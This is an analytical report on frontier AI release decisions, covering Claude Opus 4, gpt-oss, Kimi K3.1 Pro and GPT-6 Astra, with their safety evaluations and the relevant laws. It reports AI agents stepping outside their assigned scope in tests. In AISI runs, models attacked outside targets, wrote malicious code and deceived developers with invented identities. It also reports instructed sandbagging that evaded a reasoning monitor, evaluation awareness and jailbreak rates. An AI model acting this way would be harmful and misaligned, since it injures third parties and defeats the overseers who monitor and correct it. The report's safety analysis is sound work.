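Better-behaved models reduce the need for containment less than one might expect, because evaluators run these tests many times. If a model attacked an outsider in 0.3% of runs, as Mythos 5.1 did in AISI's simulations, 1,000 independent runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one attack.

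### Official guidance

On 12 November, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which covers higher-risk tests of AI models and agents, including those with safeguards reduced or disabled. It advises organisations to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also recommends limiting those permissions, using credentials that expire quickly so that any an agent steals or shares soon stop working, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

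The guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, which fits AISI's finding that Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite an explicit instruction not to. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, made a similar point when he said that detecting an incident afterwards will not be enough (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

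AISI is also working with developers on shared technical practices that could later become formal standards. The practices would be voluntary for now, since UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

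## Two release decisions in 2025: Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss

Developers usually have to decide whether to release a model before the evidence about it is complete. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each made such a decision about models that might help people make biological weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May with extra protections that it wasn't sure the model needed. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August, after testing how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b.

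### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied when Opus 4 came out, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It linked capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required protections.

All earlier Claude models had the baseline protections, ASL-2. These include training the model to refuse dangerous CBRN requests and guarding its weights (the numbers that make up the model) against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 requires defences that can withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model needs ASL-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic science or engineering background obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons.

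Anthropic compared this help with what people could achieve using the tools available in 2023. Because that baseline is fixed, the comparison shows the total increase over several models.

### The acquisition trial

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 participants, recruited through outside contractors. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps. Anthropic reports these averages:

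| Group | Score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had estimated that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was just under 2.8, which Anthropic considered too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. The statistics support that caution, because the ratio's 95% confidence interval extends above 2.8 on either reading of the ± figures. The interval runs from about 1.7 to 3.7 if they are standard deviations among nine people, and from about 1.4 to 4.4 if they are 95% margins of error.

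The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. The trial therefore could not have shown fivefold uplift, the upper figure. It could only clear a model or be inconclusive.

Sonnet 4's result was more reassuring but not conclusive. The upper limit for its ratio is about 2.5 on the first reading of the ± figures and 3.0 on the second, so the trial may not have ruled out uplift above 2.8. Anthropic also tested an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one it released.

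Every participant made critical failures, including those with Opus 4. Anthropic acknowledges that a written plan is a much weaker test than a real attempt, but used similar thresholds to be cautious.

### Why Anthropic acted without deciding

The other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below Anthropic's threshold of 27 and one fewer than the previous model. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic considered a score below 50% reassuring and one above 80% a sign that the model needed ASL-3. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task, counting the best of five attempts, and 72% on the other. Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the model over three days, saw substantially increased risk in some parts of the process but also errors that would have stopped many attackers.

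Anthropic concluded that it could clearly rule out the need for ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, but not for Opus 4. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a provisional measure and kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision after one internal team reported on the models' capabilities and another criticised the report.

After its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to build the stronger protections before it knew whether the next model would need them. Anthropic says in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it might remove them if further tests show that Opus 4 is below the threshold.

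The announcement says that the company's policy requires stronger protections unless it has determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. On that wording, doubt alone was enough to require ASL-3, although the company presents the decision in the same announcement as voluntary caution. The policy puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe, which makes sense when a mistake could kill many people and an unnecessary filter mostly just uses computing time and wrongly blocks some requests.

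### What ASL-3 added

The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check what users ask and what Claude answers, and block harmful exchanges as they happen. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic thinks the danger comes from help with long processes that require repeated conversations, so it did not design the classifiers to block single, easily found facts. It concentrated on defending against universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that reliably defeat its safeguards.

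Slower monitoring systems look for anything the classifiers missed. Anthropic also pays outside researchers who report universal jailbreaks, and aims to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of a discovery. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for exemptions, which Anthropic can withdraw.

The new safeguards blocked every harmful answer when Anthropic repeated its tests of harmful biology requests. That is encouraging, but the tests used simple, single requests, and a determined attacker would try harder. Outside testers had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic says it fixed.

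More than 100 security controls protect the weights, because a thief who copied them could run Claude without the classifiers. For example, two people must authorise access, and limits on outgoing data slow the copying of such large files.

### Why an open-weight model needs a different test

Most of these protections work only while the model runs on systems the developer controls. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without classifiers or monitoring and train it further to remove its refusals. The developer can't revoke access or add safeguards to copies people already have.

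Developers of earlier open-weight models often estimated the danger by reporting how reliably a model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this measures only the released version. On one set of long questions about biological threats, gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. A version that the OpenAI researchers modified to be as harmful as possible scored above their estimate for human experts.

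The researchers assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They made one modified version for biology and another for cybersecurity, and released neither. They did not make one for AI self-improvement, OpenAI's other category of severe risk, because the model seemed too far from that category's threshold.

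### What OpenAI found

The study tested whether the modified models reached OpenAI's High level, and whether gpt-oss would noticeably improve on existing open-weight models. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

For the first question, OpenAI mainly compared the modified biology model with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below High. The modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. In four tests run with SecureBio, the two models performed similarly on average. The modified model was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

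The modified cybersecurity model scored below o3 on every test. It improved only slightly on the original gpt-oss, which had never refused the hacking tasks. Without hints, all three models failed every attempt at five simulated networks, so those attempts showed no difference between them.

For the second question, OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss's biology results with those of three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The modified gpt-oss was generally the most capable, but on most tests at least one of the others came close. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing what open models could do. They did not modify the competing models, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them.

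OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers saw an early draft and unpublished details, and had a one-hour discussion with the researchers. OpenAI acted on nine of the 12 recommendations the reviewers marked as highly urgent and on two of the other ten. The changes included a new test of laboratory troubleshooting and an updated virology test. The reviewers' assessment of the method doesn't mean that they endorsed the release.

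OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified models did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, and the company published the weights on 5 August. Within weeks, the New York University researchers had built their ransomware prototype on both gpt-oss models. This shows how quickly others can adapt an open model, though it doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding.

### Comparing the two decisions

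Anthropic applied extra protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a dangerous level of uplift. OpenAI released gpt-oss because it judged that the model had not reached that level, and because similar models were already available. Anthropic could later relax or tighten its protections, but OpenAI could not revise its decision after release, which is a reason to want a wider margin of safety for an open model.

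OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss was below High depends heavily on its earlier judgement of o3. No novices took part in the study, so it doesn't measure uplift directly. Just before the release, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so the gap between an acceptable model and one that needed stronger safeguards may have been small.

The comparison with other open models has a different weakness, which is that the result depends on what has already been released. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was running its tests, and this made gpt-oss look like less of an advance. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of such releases could raise the risk step by step, and say that developers should also consider the absolute risk.

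The study also estimated only what an attacker could do with mid-2025 methods. The researchers say they may have underestimated the worst case because their software tools were simple and their data was limited. Anyone who still has the weights can try again with better tools.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics of such decisions object to the small number of participants. Gupta and colleagues at Amazon also say that Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal assessments relied on qualitative judgement, without control groups or statistical thresholds set in advance. This is too harsh on the Opus 4 trial, which had a control group and numerical limits, but its groups of about nine people were still very small.

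Small samples matter less when the developer responds to uncertainty by adding protections. Anthropic didn't need to prove that Opus 4 was dangerous before adding protections, so an imprecise result led to more caution. The same imprecision is a greater problem for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released with weaker protections.

Another objection is that the companies set and interpret their own thresholds. The forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, published around the time of the Opus 4 release, notes that such policies are voluntary. Anthropic's (2026) public log of policy changes shows that it narrowed the ASL-3 security requirement on 14 May 2025, the same month it first applied ASL-3. The change excluded all sophisticated insiders, whereas the requirement had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

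In the company's favour, the log also records failures that outsiders might not have discovered, such as tests that lacked basic elicitation techniques. The company's board and an independent trust received the Opus 4 results. This oversight makes a careless decision less likely, but the company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

The published reports also leave out information that could change a reader's view of the decision. Anthropic withholds some of its CBRN thresholds and results, and the details of its threat models. It published limits for individual tests but no rule for combining them, so outsiders can't tell what result would have led it to release Opus 4 under ASL-2. The trial ratio was already within the range Anthropic called acceptable. STREAM, a review cited by Gupta and colleagues, found that no developer's model report met all its criteria for reporting chemical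 and biological evaluations.

Anthropic replies that publishing these details could make attempted misuse more likely, and says that it gave its complete assessment to outside testing partners. The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold descriptions of dangerous tasks, but a weaker reason to withhold how the company weighs the results, since it can explain its decision rule without revealing how to make anything dangerous.

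### Anthropic's policy in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, still commits the company to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It also commits the company to protections that are at least as strong, and cover more kinds of use, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to create new chemical or biological weapons.

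The largest change concerns what happens if Anthropic can't make a model safe enough. The old policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It promises to follow the recommendations in some situations where it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

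Anthropic now also publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports, which explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. It describes the goals in the roadmaps as targets, not firm commitments. Since April, the independent trust has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In a post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause, but defends nearly all the changes. The research organisation GovAI gives qualified support. In GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it says that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but that the overall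 effect depends on how Anthropic applies the policy and how other companies react.

The new policy would probably not have changed the protections for Opus 4, because Anthropic had them ready. It would matter more if Anthropic could not control a model's risks and a competitor was about to release a similar model. The old promise would have required Anthropic to hold its own model back. The new policy allows a pause but doesn't always require one, and it makes competitors' behaviour part of the decision, as it was for gpt-oss.

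### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Any safeguard for an open-weight model has to be part of the weights. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to build in such a safeguard by removing cyberattack material from the training data of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company announced the limits before publishing the weights.

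Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot had noticed the model's hacking ability rising as training continued, although it had not set out to teach the model to hack. The company removed security-related data from two stages of training and kept general coding tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal, using its own test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives scores for two other open models on the same test:

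| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it took away only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and an attacker who can solve 81% of such tasks is still very capable.

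Moonshot says it aimed to avoid extending what open models can do in cybersecurity. By its own figures it succeeded, because the released model does not outscore DeepSeek's model, whereas the untrimmed version would have. Outsiders can't verify this comparison because Moonshot used an internal test. Moonshot also argues that open access helps defenders, who can use the model to check old code.

OpenAI had a similar experience with biology. It filtered hazardous material out of the gpt-oss training data and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets. When the researchers compared gpt-oss with a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way, they found no substantial effect on biology scores. Neither company removed everything relevant, and a model can acquire some dangerous skills from ordinary science or programming, so these results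 don't show that more thorough removal would fail.

One advantage of removing data over training a model to refuse is that an attacker has to teach the model the dangerous knowledge. A model trained to refuse may still have that knowledge, and an attacker can reach it by removing the refusals. How much protection removing data gives depends on how hard the teaching is. Moonshot's comparison covers the model as released, so it doesn't measure that difficulty. A worst-case study like OpenAI's could measure how much of the lost 9.5 points a skilled attacker could restore and how much that would cost.

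## GPT-6 Astra: release after the highest cyber rating

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the highest cybersecurity rating in its safety policy. It released the model two days later but kept the weights private, so it could use monitoring, account checks and limits on who could use which functions, as well as safeguards in the weights. Moonshot and the gpt-oss team had to build their safeguards into the weights because anyone could download them.

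### What the two levels require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It has two levels for cybersecurity.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Secure the model, and have safeguards against misuse before release and against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use |
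| Critical | Without human help, find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards for this level, and have safeguards during development as well as before release |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High capabilities could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capabilities could open new ones. A Critical model is dangerous even if OpenAI never releases it, because someone could steal it or it could attack other systems during training.

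The rating determines which safeguards a model needs, and the release decision depends on whether those safeguards are good enough. Staff first send the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, a report on the model's capabilities. A second report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguard against each and the evidence that it works. The group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. A Critical model can therefore be released if the leadership concludes that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard for which the framework gives no numerical threshold.

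### Four weeks in August

OpenAI had treated some of its models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026. On the night of 6 August, after several days of testing Astra, it concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model was Critical. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

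Some training had already stopped because of the Hugging Face incident in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the company's latest models. The company's largest planned training run and many Astra workloads were still on hold. Under the new monitoring rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

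The large run restarted on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said in the same post that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

### What moved the rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company had replaced the two automated tests it used to detect High capability with harder ones, because the old tests had become too easy.

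Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is the weakest part of the case for the rating. OpenAI counts 41 flaws in the benchmark, whereas MindFort reported 20, the number in OpenAI's newer internal version. A model gets full credit for a flaw if any of its five attempts succeeds. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different one it recalled from training. The newer version contains only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends. On these, Astra ran code of its choice far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It also found and used two zero-days, which is directly relevant to the definition of Critical.

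Two other tests compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. One required the models to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Given four attempts at each task, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%. The other, Sandbox Bench, has 22 challenges modelled on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally. All but one of the vulnerabilities in these challenges are zero-days. Astra solved ten challenges and Sol solved one.

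The closest match to the Critical definition came from tests supervised by OpenAI's security experts, who could intervene for safety and check the results but could not give Astra ideas or steer its research. Astra had web access and could run up to 64 subagents (helper agents) in parallel. It took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers and withheld the product names.

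These results are impressive, but the definition requires success against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI describes only two such targets in detail and doesn't report how many others it tried. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The difference may come partly from elicitation, since Irregular tested without public internet access. OpenAI's framework allows a judgement based on all the evidence, and rating the model too high would mostly cause delay and unnecessary refusals. UK AISI's Zero Energy results later supported the rating.

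OpenAI also rated Astra High for biology and chemistry. On one unpublished test of laboratory know-how, Astra answered 63% of questions correctly, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%. The higher score is an upper limit on what the model knows, so it is safer to use when refusals hide the model's ability.

### How well the safeguards held

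Without the surrounding filters, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick a model into giving prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. The comparison favours Astra because attacker programs wrote the prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker program it had not used in training, to check whether Astra had only learned to recognise familiar tricks.

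The share of prompts that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, about a fifth of the earlier share. If each success with Astra could do more than five times as much damage as one with Sol, the risk would still be higher than before with this layer alone. Attackers can also retry. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried eight would have about a 51% chance of getting at least one through.

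Other safeguards should make that harder. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity and its conversations, and a second model blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts that keep trying. Four private companies searched for jailbreaks, using more information about the safeguards than an ordinary user has, and found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it has added mitigations.

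The main restriction at launch was on Astra's advanced cyber functions. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra was limited to defensive work, such as reviewing code for flaws, and blocked from creating exploits. A small group of testers had fuller access first, and vetted users would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration of an exploit with ordinary access, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Its completion rate for requests to carry out simulated attacks rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

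Defenders need these functions to tell which flaws are urgent. But anyone who takes over a vetted account also gets them, so the protection depends on OpenAI's identity checks as well as on the model. OpenAI lists compromised accounts as a threat and requires individual members of the programme to turn on stronger account security.

OpenAI also monitors the released model for misaligned actions, meaning those its users did not authorise. The monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a task. The monitor runs while Astra is working, so some harm may happen before it intervenes. It does not cover one of OpenAI's older developer interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time.

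OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers told the models to write their reasoning in a particular way, Astra complied in 61% of medium-length samples and Sol in 16%. They also told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, but nearly all of Sol's.

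OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra deliberately underperforming. Underperformance can't have lowered Astra's cyber rating, which is already the highest possible. It matters more for biology and AI self-improvement, where a model that hid its ability could be rated too low. However, Astra was instructed to underperform, so the experiment shows that it can do so but not that it tends to. Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better in some tests, and in one caught every attack.

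### Two tests of staying in scope

OpenAI's strongest evidence that Astra keeps to its assigned task comes from a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The researchers took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second copy of the answer in nearby systems that the agent had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on those systems in 55% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the real problem in 1.3% of runs. When OpenAI repeated the test later in September with small changes, Sol tried to attack the nearby systems in 60% of runs and Astra never did.

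UK AISI based its test on its own July incident. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated world where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took unsanctioned action against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It wrote malicious contributions to open-source software and invented identities to deceive the developers. On 28 September, UK AISI announced that Astra takes unsanctioned action more often than previous OpenAI models.

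The two tests rank Astra and Sol in opposite orders. One possible reason is that Astra learned to leave the systems around a test alone but didn't learn to do the same with other people's software. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on planted targets like those in its own test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

Alternatively, Astra may have attacked because it realised that AISI's world was simulated. It often considered this in its reasoning and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation, but AISI could not tell how much this influenced Astra's actions. This explanation is only partly reassuring, because models in the real incidents also excused their actions by calling real people simulated.

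In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to lead to violations, Astra considered the scope of the task every time, so it was not simply unaware of the limits. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. A clearer instruction not to use the internet cut the share of runs with violations from 12% to 2 in 500, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1.4%. Users can easily add this instruction, but those who leave it out still face the 12% rate.

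OpenAI included these figures in the system card, so the 28 September announcement did not reveal a problem the company had missed. OpenAI gave more weight to a broader comparison, in which it replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with each model. Its monitor flagged serious misaligned behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. This comparison better reflects most customers' experience, but the AISI test is closer to the situations in which agents have attacked outsiders.

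Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that 41% to 51% of samples contained reasoning in which Astra mentioned being evaluated, depending on how long it could reason. Apollo therefore did not treat low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. On 9 September, OpenAI amended the card to emphasise that a test without failures does not establish that a model will behave reliably elsewhere.

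### The developer as judge

The objection that Anthropic sets and interprets its own thresholds applies to OpenAI too. OpenAI can reject its advisory group's recommendation. It can also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. If it does, it must acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the competitor and judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase.

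The 2025 revision also stopped treating persuasion as a tracked risk. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI was handing society a responsibility it could not handle alone. Another post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that nobody can tell how much assurance the safeguards against misuse have to provide, a criticism that applies more directly to Astra.

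The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards and security standards for that level. This rule is the hardest to reconcile with what happened, because OpenAI paused much of its work in August but continued smaller-scale training. It could reply that it had not yet confirmed the rating, and that the safeguards existed by the time it did. But it had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, 11 days after saying that Astra might have reached that level, OpenAI still described the update as future work. Its August announcements and the system card describe Astra's protections at length, but they don't set a general standard for Critical models that an outsider could use to check the decision.

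OpenAI's case for releasing Astra rests partly on its conduct. It gave the model the rating that brought the heaviest obligations, delayed an important product and accepted large costs. It let outside organisations test Astra before release and published unfavourable results. It also argues that defenders should have such tools before attackers do, and that Astra resists misuse and stays within restrictions better than the model it replaced.

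This is good evidence that OpenAI took the process seriously, but weaker evidence that it reached the right answer, because each outside group examined only part of the system and the card doesn't report that any of them judged the safeguards sufficient as a whole. The full report on the safeguards is internal, though OpenAI, like Anthropic, could publish its limits without helping attackers. If it had announced beforehand how often a model may attack outsiders in a test like AISI's, readers could judge whether attacks in 60 of 499 runs were acceptable.

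### Anthropic's narrower release of Mythos Preview

Five months earlier, Anthropic had faced a similar choice and restricted access to the whole model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that on 7 April Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a chosen group of technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared the model's hacking abilities, and that it was the first AI company to do this with a new model. OpenAI was then preparing a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners.

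A developer that gives access to only a few known companies can vet each one and depend less on refusals and filters. But everyone else goes without the model, including small organisations with networks to defend and people whose work has nothing to do with security. OpenAI's approach lets far more people benefit, but its safeguards have to prevent misuse by anyone who can open an account.

Astra got a wider release than Mythos Preview even though it was more capable at cyberattacks. In AISI's tests, Astra reliably defeated a harder network than the one Mythos Preview defeated only some of the time. The two companies may both have been right, since OpenAI had several more months to develop safeguards, and a weaker model with poor safeguards can be more dangerous than a stronger one with good safeguards. But a model's capability is a poor predictor of how widely its developer will release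 it.

### What the law required in late 2026

No law in the European Union or the United States required OpenAI to get a regulator's approval before releasing Astra. The laws in force dealt mainly with testing, disclosure and incident reporting.

The EU's AI Act has the strongest requirements. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it (including with adversarial tests), reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines.

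A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, agree to assess specific risks, including cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. They also agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model, normally by the time it goes on the market, and to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. The developer still judges the risks first, but the AI Office sees the reasoning and can challenge it.

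California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies on companies' own policies. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

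The California law partly addresses the objection that a company can ignore or quietly rewrite its own rules. If the law covers a company, breaking a promise such as OpenAI's to halt development could have legal consequences. But the company still decides what to promise, and a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one.

New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to Astra's release.

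In Congress, three major proposals would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ most in what happens before a release:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. Under such a law, OpenAI's conclusion that Astra's safeguards were sufficient would have been an application, and the regulator would have made the decision.
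- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would cover attacks like those in the 2026 incidents. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

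## Why the cases give different answers about uplift

The table compares the main cases. Its last column shows how each result would probably mislead someone who took it as the uplift a real attacker could have got from the same models.

| Case | Compared with | Models from | Safeguards | Result | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues: 101 phishing targets | Generic and expert emails | 2024 | On | 54% clicked, against 12% (generic) and 54% (expert) | Too high: a click is not a loss |
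| Raz and colleagues: ransomware agents | Nothing | 2025 | As released | Attacks worked in 65–95% of runs | Too high: agents started inside the machine |
| Aguirre and colleagues: 157 less skilled attackers | People without AI | 2025 | On | +18 points for novices on the easiest chain, not significant | Too low: chatbots, not agents |
| Zhang and colleagues: 57 novices, written biology tasks | People with the internet | 2025 | On | About 17% right, against 5% | Too high: no laboratory work |
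| Hong and colleagues: 153 novices in a laboratory | People with the internet | 2025 | Classifiers off | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% | Probably too low: weak use of the models |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4, 8–10 people per group | People with the internet | 2025 | Off | Plans scored 63%, against 25% | Too high: every participant made critical failures |
| OpenAI: gpt-oss modified for harm | The closed model o3 | 2025 | Removed | Similar in biology, lower in hacking | Too low: attackers may have better tools |
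| Irregular and UK AISI: GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | Off at AISI | 86 of 226 challenges, against 34; all 11 completed Zero Energy runs, against none | Too high: no live defenders |
| UK AISI: agents in the July 2026 incident | Nothing | 2026 | Partly off | 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs | Unclear: the test didn't measure uplift |

Models look most dangerous when they work alone or help people write something, and much less dangerous when people have to carry out the work themselves. The cases differ in many ways, so comparing any two can't isolate one cause.

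### One step or the whole task

Written tests can show more uplift than hands-on trials partly because they usually measure whether people know what to do, while the trials measure whether they finish. Suppose 30% of people know what to do without a model and 90% know with one. To finish, they must also complete two manual steps, each with a 40% chance of success whether or not they use the model. The model then raises the share who know what to do by 60 percentage points, but the share who finish by only 9.6 points, from 4.8% to 14.4%.

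The model triples the success rate in both cases, but the absolute uplift is 60 percentage points on the written test and less than 10 in the hands-on trial. An 80% chance of detecting the effect would take about ten people per group on the written test and about 150 per group in the hands-on trial.

Hong and colleagues, who ran the Active Site laboratory trial, had about half that number. Their 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have doubled the completion rate without the trial showing it. If the models had tripled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had a 73% chance of detecting it.

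This can't be the whole explanation, though. In Zhang's study, models raised novices' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test about fivefold. If a benefit of that size had carried over to the laboratory, the trial would almost certainly have detected it.

### Elicitation and token budgets

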